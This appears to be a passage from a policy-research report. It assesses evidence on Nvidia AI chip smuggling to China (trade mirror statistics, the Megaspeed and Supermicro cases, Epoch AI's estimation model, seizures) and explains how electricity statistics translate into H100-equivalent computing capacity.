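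Differences in how countries classify the same goods are harder to rule out. Taiwan and the United States nearly agreed on their total trade under the three computer codes, yet differed almost fourfold on one of them. The mismatch for servers is larger, with China's figure more than six times Malaysia's, but the comparison between Taiwan and the United States isn't enough to establish what is normal.

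A better test would be to add up trade under the same three codes for Malaysia and China. If Malaysia recorded about $3 billion more in exports of computer parts than China recorded in imports of them, the missing servers were probably filed under the wrong code. They could still have been smuggled, since smugglers may mislabel servers on purpose. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers falsely declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press (2026).

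The most plausible innocent cause of a mismatch between the two countries' figures is trade through a third place. China's published import figures normally go by the country where the goods were made, while Malaysia's export figures go by the destination on the exporter's declaration. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, who resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, China correctly records imports from Malaysia and Malaysia correctly records exports to Hong Kong. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* (2025) describes Malaysia as a major hub for making AI servers, so the country has the factories for such a trade.

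The same rule could hide smuggling, because a server made in Taiwan that only passed through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese. It would add to the Malaysian gap only if the importer declared Malaysia as the origin.

Freight and timing together can explain less than a tenth of the gap, but indirect trade and classification could in principle explain all of it. The totals therefore support only Epoch AI's claim that the data are "consistent with" smuggling. Data on the number of servers would help to show whether smuggling explains the gap. If the missing $3.2 billion was ordinary servers at $5,000 each, China should have recorded about 640,000 extra machines, compared with only about 12,000 if it was eight-chip H100 servers.

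### Records of single shipments

Unlike national totals, individual customs declarations can identify the goods and companies involved. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Southeast Asian trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s. At that price, the shipments contained about 400 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling is 660,000 H100e, more than 1,600 times as large.

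C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts.

C4ADS says that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only those that a document explicitly mentioned. A server labeled as computer parts would not appear in such a search. The shipments show which routes people have used, but nobody can estimate a total from them without knowing what share of smugglers describe their goods accurately. Governments may also not have confirmed the routes. Outlook India reports that the Indian government has not confirmed any comparable smuggling through India.

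### Megaspeed's missing chips

The largest gap at a single importer between chips imported and chips counted on site is at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of the Chinese gaming firm 7Road in 2023. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI, which quotes both figures, estimates that the missing 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100e, assuming that 80% of them were B200s.

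This comparison avoids some of the problems of mirror statistics because it covers one company and counts chips instead of dollars. But the first figure includes every chip that arrived over more than two years, while the second includes only those Nvidia found installed. Some chips may have been in storage. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* relays a *New York Times* report that an American official visited one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Other chips may have been in a country that the catalogue didn't cover, or Megaspeed may have resold them legally.

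The two figures also need to use the same definition of a chip. Nvidia has sometimes counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs. Counted that way, a company with 50,000 Blackwell chips and 36,000 Hopper chips has 136,000 GPUs, though it has only 86,000 chips. The difference is 50,000, the same as the number of chips that seem to be missing. This match doesn't show that anyone mixed up the two counts, but an analyst should rule that out before treating the chips as missing.

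Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have such ties. In November 2026, the United States put the company on its trade blacklist because of the risk of diversion.

Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд* reported that Reuters later examined 110 of Megaspeed's internal contracts from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. That is nearly three times Megaspeed's known imports, so converting contract values into chips would give far too high a count. The documents don't name the final users of the computing or show any hardware entering China. If Chinese companies were renting the chips remotely, the chips would count towards the computing capacity available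 to those companies but not towards the capacity inside China.

### Adding up the known cases

Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates all chip smuggling up to the end of 2025. It combines two separate estimates, one based on cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and one based on the market for smuggled chips in China.

The first estimate starts with twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI rounds this to nearly 300,000. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total. One involves Megaspeed and the other involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker.

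American prosecutors accuse the Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that redirected them to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. But the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the front company's brokers sent most of the servers to China.

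If only the $510 million reached China, the Supermicro case would shrink to about 29,000 H100e. If Megaspeed's missing chips also had an innocent explanation, the total for all twelve cases would fall from 282,000 to 59,000 H100e. Because these cases are allegations, the public record does not establish a minimum number of smuggled chips, although Epoch AI is almost certain the true number exceeds 300,000 H100e.

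The model discounts the allegations before scaling them up:

T = (Σ cᵢ × aᵢ) × r / d

T is the estimated total, cᵢ is the capacity alleged in case i, and aᵢ is the share of that capacity that reached China. The overall reliability of the reporting is r, and d is the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light.

Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips ended up there. The next table uses the midpoint of each range and leaves the smaller cases unchanged for simplicity.

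| Case | Alleged H100e | Share that reached China | H100e after discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 75% | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 50% | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's median estimate for the reliability of reporting is 80%, which reduces the 191,000 to about 153,000. The final estimate then depends on the detection rate.

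| Detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI chose a median rate of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it puts detection at 25% and 33% respectively. It argues that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

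Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The model probably uses the interval in the note, because the accompanying median of 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, whereas the geometric mean of 10% and 80% is 28%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, which it could lower by about 65,000 H100e.

A bigger problem is that a single detection rate has to cover operations of very different sizes. At a rate of 25%, about 460,000 H100e of smuggling remains undetected, which is more than four times the size of the discounted Supermicro case. If operations that large are harder to hide than small ones, the detection rate by volume is above 25% and the total is lower. On the other hand, cases take time to become public. The Commerce Department stopped shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before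 the indictment made the allegations public, so other investigations into shipments from 2025 may still have been secret in April 2026.

### Counting the sellers in China

The second half of the model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Because the trade is legal inside China, sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. The following month, the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips, and its reporters spoke to 11.

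For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, gives roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the estimate to 144,000.

Sales per seller is by far the less certain input, because its range covers a factor of nearly 60. Epoch AI's simulation includes good and bad years that affect all sellers together, but also varies each seller's sales individually. Using one value for every seller would make the total vary far too much, while drawing each value independently would let high and low values cancel and make the total look more certain than it is. The estimate could still count a chip twice if one broker sells it to another.

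This half gives a median of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The *Financial Times* provides a partial check. It reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100e. At that pace, a full year would total roughly 180,000 H100e, well below Epoch AI's final estimate of 480,000 for 2025. However, the newspaper's figure was a minimum for the sales it could trace.

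Epoch AI combines the two halves by repeatedly taking a random result from each and averaging them, with more weight on the known cases. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, and the 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of this interval is higher than that of either half because the two simulations seldom produce very low numbers in the same draw, so the average is seldom very low.

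That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two halves are unrelated, but they are partly related. Five of the known cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI can't tell how many of the chips in the *Financial Times* report came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

### How much the published estimates agree

Two earlier estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended their estimate to 2025. The next table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians.

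| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The annual medians don't add up exactly to the medians for the two years combined because the distributions are skewed.

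Epoch AI's total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e because of the mix of models it assumes. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were Hoppers and the rest mostly older A100s, while CNAS put the Hopper share at about 67%. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were Blackwells, because the *Financial Times* described the B200 as the most widely available model and the Supermicro indictment also covers it. The mix also explains most of the growth in Epoch AI's estimates between 2024 and 2025, when the estimated number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds and their total capacity tripled.

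The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because the estimates share inputs. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 as its starting point for 2025, and Epoch AI took its 2024 number of sellers and its sales per seller from CNAS. If the typical seller moved half as many chips as CNAS assumed, all three estimates would be too high. Only Epoch AI's list of known cases is largely independent of that assumption, but it depends on the detection rate.

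Epoch AI also publishes quarterly figures, but it didn't observe quarterly smuggling. For 2024, it split its annual total among the quarters in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise in the quarterly figures during that year therefore reflects Nvidia's output and isn't evidence that smuggling was accelerating.

### The allegation of 240,000 chips

In late 2026, The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network including Megaspeed had helped move at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023. The chips were mostly H100s and H200s, worth about $7.5 billion. Outlook India reported that Reuters could not verify the allegation.

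The total of 240,000 chips is difficult to reconcile with Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's equipment. If Megaspeed imported 136,000 of them, the other 104,000 must have come through other companies. But 86,000 of Megaspeed's chips were apparently still in its data centres when Nvidia catalogued them, so at most about 154,000 of the 240,000 could have left for China by then. The rest could have moved later, or the catalogue could be wrong. The total could also include chips that Chinese customers used remotely, an arrangement The Information also described.

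The estimate also depends on the chip models. Epoch AI assumed that most of Megaspeed's missing chips were B200s. If they were H100s and H200s, as The Information's account suggests, the 50,000 missing chips would count as 50,000 H100e instead of 111,000.

A new case of this size doesn't necessarily raise the estimate of total smuggling. Suppose an analyst replaces Megaspeed's entry in the model with 240,000 H100e and discounts it by the usual 20% for unreliable reporting. The sum before scaling up roughly doubles, from 153,000 to 300,000 H100e. Dividing by the old detection rate of 25% would give a total of 1.2 million. But finding a large case also means that more of the smuggling has been detected, so the detection rate should rise. If the total is still 660,000 H100e, the new rate is about 46%, which is within both of Epoch AI's ranges. The allegation is compatible with the April estimate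 even if it is largely true, and it makes the lowest totals less likely.

Another, much smaller case supports the same conclusion. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India. At $18,000 to $25,000 per H100e, that is about 12,000 to 17,000 H100e.

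### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg produced much stronger evidence about far fewer chips. Its reporters found the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack in a Chinese company's loan documents, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The company had offered the rack, at a Shanghai data centre, as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a product from the Taiwanese server company Gigabyte, with a model name that matched the rack.

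Gigabyte then traced the number to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* adds that Gigabyte had shipped it legally as a sample and that the customer had signed an agreement not to divert it. Megaspeed's former head had links to the data centre, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent hardware there, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026).

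The rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100e, which is less than 0.03% of Epoch AI's central estimate. But it is evidence against the objection that such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, are too big to smuggle, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said. A sample shipment would be hard to notice in trade statistics, since one rack is a tiny part of Taiwan's monthly exports to Malaysia.

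Loan records could become a useful source, because borrowers have a reason to describe valuable equipment accurately to banks. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in Chinese central-bank records of loans to companies linked to Megaspeed's former head. If all of it was Blackwell servers bought at ordinary prices, it would equal about 11,000 to 15,000 H100e. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the equipment may have been other hardware and smuggled servers cost more. Loan amounts are an even less reliable guide to the number of chips. One $14 million loan secured by a GB300 rack was about four times the rack's usual price, which suggests that other equipment also secured the loan or that the lender accepted a much higher valuation.

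### Seizures and official replies

In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12 million. Officers had found another 72 servers, worth about $13 million, in June, and they linked both shipments to the same group. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the group's seized goods at more than $25 million across at least five cases. At the prices used above, that would be about 1,000 to 1,400 H100e, or 0.2–0.3% of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in 2025. The officers didn't disclose the chip models, and the June servers were worth only about $180,000 each, so those servers may have held older or fewer chips.

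Seized chips never reached their destination, so they don't belong in China's total. Epoch AI leaves failed attempts out of its list of cases. Changes in seizures can also reflect changes in enforcement as well as in smuggling. Malaysia had no permit requirement for AI chips before July 2025, so an increase since then could come from more smuggling or from officers enforcing the new rule.

Singapore has also prosecuted suspected diversion, but under its own fraud laws, because it doesn't enforce unilateral US export controls. In March 2025 it was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). Police have since charged four people and four companies with falsely claiming that firms in Singapore would be the end users of servers. Prosecutors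 can prove that a buyer lied to a supplier without establishing where the servers went, so an analyst can't add all of the servers involved to China's total. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed.

In November, Malaysia's trade minister said there was no evidence of illegal re-exports. That is consistent with the seizures only if he meant completed shipments, and the Shanghai rack has since emerged as an apparent example of one. He has also urged Nvidia to share its checks on Malaysian buyers. According to Mint, Nvidia's board appointed an independent committee to examine whether company secrets or national security had been compromised, and the board said it had no reason so far to believe they had been.

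Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturers to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If it did, Taiwan's recorded exports to those countries should fall sharply at the end of 2026. The pause would reduce supply to smugglers and legitimate data centres alike, so the fall wouldn't show how many of the earlier exports had gone on to China.

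## Converting electricity use into computing capacity

Smuggled chips can be missing from customs and licence records, but they still need electricity. An analyst can therefore estimate how many chips a known amount of electricity could support. This simple calculation works fairly well for one data centre with a known type of chip, but poorly for a whole country, because chips differ greatly in how much they compute per watt and national statistics don't separate AI from other computing.

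### The four steps

Electricity statistics usually give energy used over a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). Converting that to H100-equivalents takes four divisions:

H100e = E / (8,760 × L × P × w)

E is the year's energy in watt-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. L is the load factor, the average power drawn as a share of the most the installed equipment can draw. P is the ratio of facility power (everything on the site, including cooling and electrical losses) to IT power (the computers alone). The last factor, w, is the IT power needed for one H100e.

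The next table follows 6.13 TWh through the formula for a fleet of H100s.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annual energy to average power | 6.13 TWh / 8,760 hours | 700 MW |
| Average power to installed capacity | 700 MW / 0.7 | 1,000 MW |
| Facility power to IT power | 1,000 MW / 1.3 | 769 MW |
| IT power to capacity | 769 MW / 1,450 W | 530,000 H100e |

The first step gives the average power for the year, but a fast-growing fleet is much bigger in December than in January. The world's AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and chip efficiency about 1.4-fold a year, so the power needed has risen about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, the power needed at the end of the year is about 1.5 times the year's average. Quarterly or monthly data reduce this error.

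The load factor is below 1 because chips are sometimes idle and engineers shut equipment down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average consumption at large AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao used 65% for the chips themselves, according to w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'*. If a country's firms leave many of their chips idle, the true load factor is lower, and an analyst who assumes 70% will undercount the country's chips.

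Epoch AI assumes that the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. The 96 sites it tracks have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, an average ratio of 1.3. These ratios are for peak load. Companies usually publish the average over a year, which is lower because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Dividing a Google site's peak facility power by 1.09 instead of 1.2 would overstate its IT power by about 10%.

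### Watts per H100e

The last factor varies most. An analyst can build it up from the chip's rated power:

w = c × s × i / h

Here c is the chip's rated power; s is the ratio of the server's power to that of its AI chips; i covers IT equipment outside the servers, such as network switches; and h is the chip's capacity in H100e.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server, based on Nvidia's specifications, which gives about 1,270 watts. Its older database of AI clusters uses this figure, but its current method for data centres multiplies it by another 1.14 to account for equipment outside the servers, which gives about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100.

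The B200 is rated at up to 1,200 watts in the NVL72 rack. The rack shares its other components among more computing power, so Epoch AI uses a lower server ratio of 1.53. Multiplying by this ratio and the same 1.14 for other equipment gives about 2,090 watts per B200. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it needs only about 830 watts per H100e.

Power use is harder to estimate for Huawei's chips because Epoch AI couldn't find rated power for some Chinese models. The calculation below assumes that an Ascend 910C, with its share of the server and network, draws as much power as an H100 does. At 0.77 H100e per chip, that is about 1,890 watts per H100e.

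Nvidia's H20 needs the most power per unit of computing capacity. The chip is rated at 400 watts and needs about 830 watts, assuming the same overheads as the H100. But it counts as only 0.15 H100e, so H20s need about 5,530 watts to supply one H100e.

### One gigawatt of each chip

One gigawatt of facility power leaves 769 MW for IT equipment if the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.3. The ranges in the last column use ratios of 1.4 and 1.2.

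| Fleet | IT watts per H100e | Chips | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 830 | 370,000 | 930,000 | 860,000–1,000,000 |
| H100 | 1,450 | 530,000 | 530,000 | 490,000–570,000 |
| Ascend 910C (assumed power) | 1,890 | 530,000 | 410,000 | 380,000–440,000 |
| H20 | 5,530 | 930,000 | 140,000 | 130,000–150,000 |

A gigawatt of B200s has 1.75 times the capacity of a gigawatt of H100s, about 2.3 times that of 910Cs and nearly seven times that of H20s. A gigawatt of 910Cs provides about 540,000 H100e if the chip's true power use is a quarter lower than assumed, and about 330,000 if it is a quarter higher. The uncertainty about the 910C's 8-bit speed matters more, because the figure falls to about 200,000 if the chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

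Differences between chips affect the estimate more than the other factors do. For the 6.13 TWh in the first example, the least favourable combination of an 80% load factor, a cooling ratio of 1.4 and 910Cs gives about 330,000 H100e. The most favourable, with a 60% load factor, a cooling ratio of 1.2 and B200s, gives about 1.17 million. The second total is 3.5 times the first. The load factor accounts for 1.33-fold of this difference, the cooling ratio for 1.17-fold, and chip type for the rest. Identifying the chips at a site therefore improves the estimate more than measuring its electricity use more accurately.

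China's fleet is especially easy to misjudge this way. Its roughly 1.5 million H20s would need about 1.6 GW of facility power and supply 224,000 H100e. An analyst who assumed that this power ran H100s would estimate about 860,000 H100e, nearly four times what the H20s would supply.

Large American sites show the same effect. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 10% more IT power than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, but Epoch AI estimates that it has 26% less computing capacity. New Carlisle's figures work out at about 1,270 watts per H100e, compared with 850 at Colossus 2, 830 at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and 810 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene. The last three are close to the B200 figure in the table, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site holds and infers them from the owner's purchases.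 The ratios may therefore reflect its assumptions about the hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power if run at full load. Dividing that by their combined capacity of 20.2 million H100e gives about 1,490 watts per H100e, or 670,000 H100e per gigawatt. This global average falls between the figures for the H100 and the B200, as expected for a fleet that mixes those two generations with other chips.

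### Which megawatts a source means

Sources may report a data centre's power for the chips alone, all the IT equipment or the whole facility. The power figures in Epoch AI's chip sales data cover the chips alone. Doubling them gives only a rough estimate of facility power, as Epoch AI's more detailed breakdown for B200 racks gives a multiple of 2.44 (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4). Mistaking the chip figure for facility power would therefore understate a fleet's electricity needs by more than half.

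The difference affects the earlier estimate that Malaysia's servers from Taiwan would need 470 MW, about half of the country's data-centre capacity, because that estimate used the rough doubling. For the same 333,000 H100s, the fuller calculation gives 480 MW of IT power and 630 MW of facility power. Property firms usually quote the IT power that a building can supply to its tenants. If AMRO's capacity figures do the same, the servers would still need about half of the country's capacity. If the figures are for facility power, the share rises to about two-thirds, which would make it harder to fit all the servers into Malaysian buildings.

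### The same power in later years

An old conversion factor underestimates the computing capacity of new hardware. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has improved by about 40% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per watt in leading systems rose more slowly, by 34% a year, almost entirely because owners adopted more efficient chips. The 75% improvement from the H100 to the B200 in about two years also fits the slower rate.

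Small differences in the annual rate build up quickly. The next table starts with one gigawatt of H100s and assumes the owner replaces them all with current chips after three years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain after three years | Capacity of the same gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34-fold | 2.4-fold | 1.3 million H100e |
| 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | 1.5 million H100e |
| 1.6-fold | 4.1-fold | 2.2 million H100e |

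If computing capacity per watt grew 1.6-fold a year, the same power would support about four times the capacity after three years, but that is faster than either measured rate. Capacity could double within about two years with no change in measured electricity use, so a limit on a country's power use would not be a stable limit on its AI capacity.

The gain depends on whether the owner can buy the new chips, so an analyst should check the world's rate of improvement against the chips available in China before applying it there.

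Power per chip has risen while power per H100e has fallen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 GW. That is 4,500 watts of facility power per chip, compared with about 1,900 for an H100. Dividing a future site's power by today's watts per chip would overstate the number of chips and probably understate their capacity.

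### Looking for two gigawatts in China

Suppose someone in China secretly built 2 GW of AI data centres. If filled with 910C chips, they would have the computing capacity of about 820,000 H100s, nearly three-quarters of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million for all Chinese customers. At a 70% load factor, they would use 12.3 TWh of electricity a year.

China used 10,368.2 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The hidden fleet would account for 0.12% of that. Consumption grew 5% that year, or about 494 TWh, so even if the whole fleet had started up during the year, it would have contributed only about 2.5% of the growth. Services and households accounted for half of the increase (China Information News, 2026), so ordinary growth could easily have masked the fleet's electricity use.

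The latest figures lead to the same conclusion. etnet's *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026) reports that China used 8,944.2 TWh of electricity from January to October 2026, 3.7% more than a year earlier. The hidden fleet would have used about 10.2 TWh in those months, or 0.11% of the total and 3.2% of the growth.

Weather alone changes total electricity use by more than the hidden fleet would. Household consumption in October 2026 was 6.4% lower than a year earlier, mainly because October 2025 was unusually hot in eastern and central China, according to World Journal's *中國10月全社會用電量 同比增長1.6%* (2026). That was a fall of about 7.4 TWh, compared with the roughly 1 TWh the hidden fleet would have used that month.

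Nobody could find such a fleet by looking at national electricity consumption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on chips and their supply chain rather than on detecting secret data centres. It argues that covert sites may be hard to find and that developers could spread a training run over many smaller ones, whereas few companies make the chips. National electricity totals support the point that covert sites are hard to find, but a meter on a single site is much more informative, since 2 GW is far more than most buildings use.

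### What the official statistics measure

Statistics on data centres' electricity use should show AI's growth more clearly than national totals do. But the methods behind these statistics vary widely, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, has to model much of what national authorities don't measure.

| Source | How it gets the figure | When the figure appears | Is AI separate? |
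|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) | Electricity meters | About six months after the year ends | No |
| China's National Energy Administration | Reported consumption, presumably from meters | About three weeks after the month ends | No |
| US Energy Information Administration (EIA), projections | Model | In an annual outlook | No |
| EIA, proposed survey | Reports from data-centre operators | First collection in 2027, for the year before | Questions not yet published |
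| IEA | Model | In periodic reports | Only as a result of the model |

Ireland has the best measured series on data centre electricity use. According to the CSO, data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015. The meter records don't label data centres, so statisticians identify them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what the largest customers do. They could miss a data centre that belongs to a company in another business, or one whose operator uses an unfamiliar name.

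If all of that electricity went to H100s, Ireland would have about 660,000 of them. The true figure must be far lower, because Irish data centres already used 5,273 GWh in 2022, before the AI boom. The increase since then would support about 210,000 H100s, or B200s equivalent to about 360,000 H100s. This isn't a firm upper limit, because an operator could have replaced ordinary servers with AI chips without using more power.

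China's energy administration publishes data faster, releasing October's figures on 23 November. Electricity use by "internet data services" was 9.9 TWh that month, up 34.7% from a year earlier. The monthly announcements don't define this category, so an outsider can't tell whether it includes data centres that banks, universities or car makers run for themselves.

The category still makes AI easier to detect. Its consumption was 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8%. The hidden fleet would have made up about 11% of that consumption and, if it was new that year, about 39% of the growth, provided its operator reported its electricity use under the right heading. A jump of that size would be noticeable, though an ordinary expansion of cloud services could also cause it.

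Converting the growth in electricity use into chips gives a very wide range. The category used about 26 TWh more than in the same months of 2025, or roughly 5 GW of extra facility power at a 70% load factor. If all of that power went to AI, it could run enough H20s to provide 700,000 H100e, or enough 910Cs to provide 2.1 million. If only a quarter did, the figures would be 175,000 and 525,000 H100e.

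Comparing different months of the year can also mislead. China Daily's *Power use up in EV charging sector* (2026) gives 9.9 TWh for July, the same as October's figure. A sector growing by 35–40% a year should use about 8% more after three months. Cooler weather probably reduced the power needed for cooling enough to offset the growth in computing, so an analyst should compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

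The United States has more AI capacity than any other country but no comparable series of measured data-centre electricity use. *Data center electricity use on the rise* (OK Energy Today, 2026) reports that the EIA's long-term projections model the electricity used by servers and their cooling. The projections rest on assumptions, such as how much more cooling a data centre needs than ordinary floor space, so they can't be used to check chip counts independently.

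EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot surveys of data centres in March, covering Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the electricity use, cooling systems and servers of at least one data centre. The questions about servers could help to separate AI from ordinary computing, which an electricity meter can't do.

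On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual national survey of every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. A site at that threshold could hold about 690 H100s or 480 B200s, so the survey would cover almost any site of interest. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year. The notice doesn't list the questions or say whether companies would have to answer, and the EIA would publish only aggregate results. The survey still needs federal approval and could face lawsuits. The EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two companies sued, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*.

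Utilities may provide another record of computing sites. Congress passed a bill on 1 December that requires the EIA to include these sites in Form 861, its annual survey of electricity suppliers, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Federal regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 MW or more. A 50 MW site could hold about 26,000 H100s, or 18,000 B200s with a capacity of 46,000 H100e. The list would help find large sites, but it wouldn't show what equipment they contained.

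The IEA's estimates cover the whole world. Its *Electricity demand growth in 2025* (2026) links to a series on data-centre consumption for 2020 to 2035, which combines estimates of past years with projections. Voltgrid News reports that the IEA expects consumption to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, which implies a starting level of about 500 TWh.

If that was roughly the level in 2025, it can be used to check the 30 GW that Epoch AI calculated for all AI chips. At a 70% load factor, 30 GW means an average of 21 GW at the end of the year, and about 14 GW over the whole year after allowing for growth. That comes to about 120 TWh, or a quarter of the IEA's total, which is close to JLL's estimate of about 20% for AI's share of data-centre capacity. The figures are therefore broadly compatible.

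Epoch AI got its 30 GW figure by multiplying chip sales by rated power, so converting it back into H100e would only recover the sales estimate, not provide a new count of chips. Before using a modelled figure for AI's electricity use, analysts should check whether the modeller started with chip shipments.

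## Separating AI from other users of electricity

An electricity meter records how much power a site draws, but not what the site does with it. To find AI data centres in a utility's records, an analyst has to look for their typical pattern of use and then rule out other sites that share it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this pattern as a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most offices and shops use much less power at night, so this test excludes them, but many factories and other computing sites pass it.

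### Ordinary loads that resemble an AI data centre

The sizes in this table are approximate, and individual sites vary widely.

| Site | Power | Over the day | Cooling | Grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | Under 1 MW to 1,000 MW | Steady | Chillers or cooling towers | Own substation if large |
| Conventional data centre | 0.1 MW to over 100 MW | Fairly steady | Chillers or cooling towers | Own substation if large |
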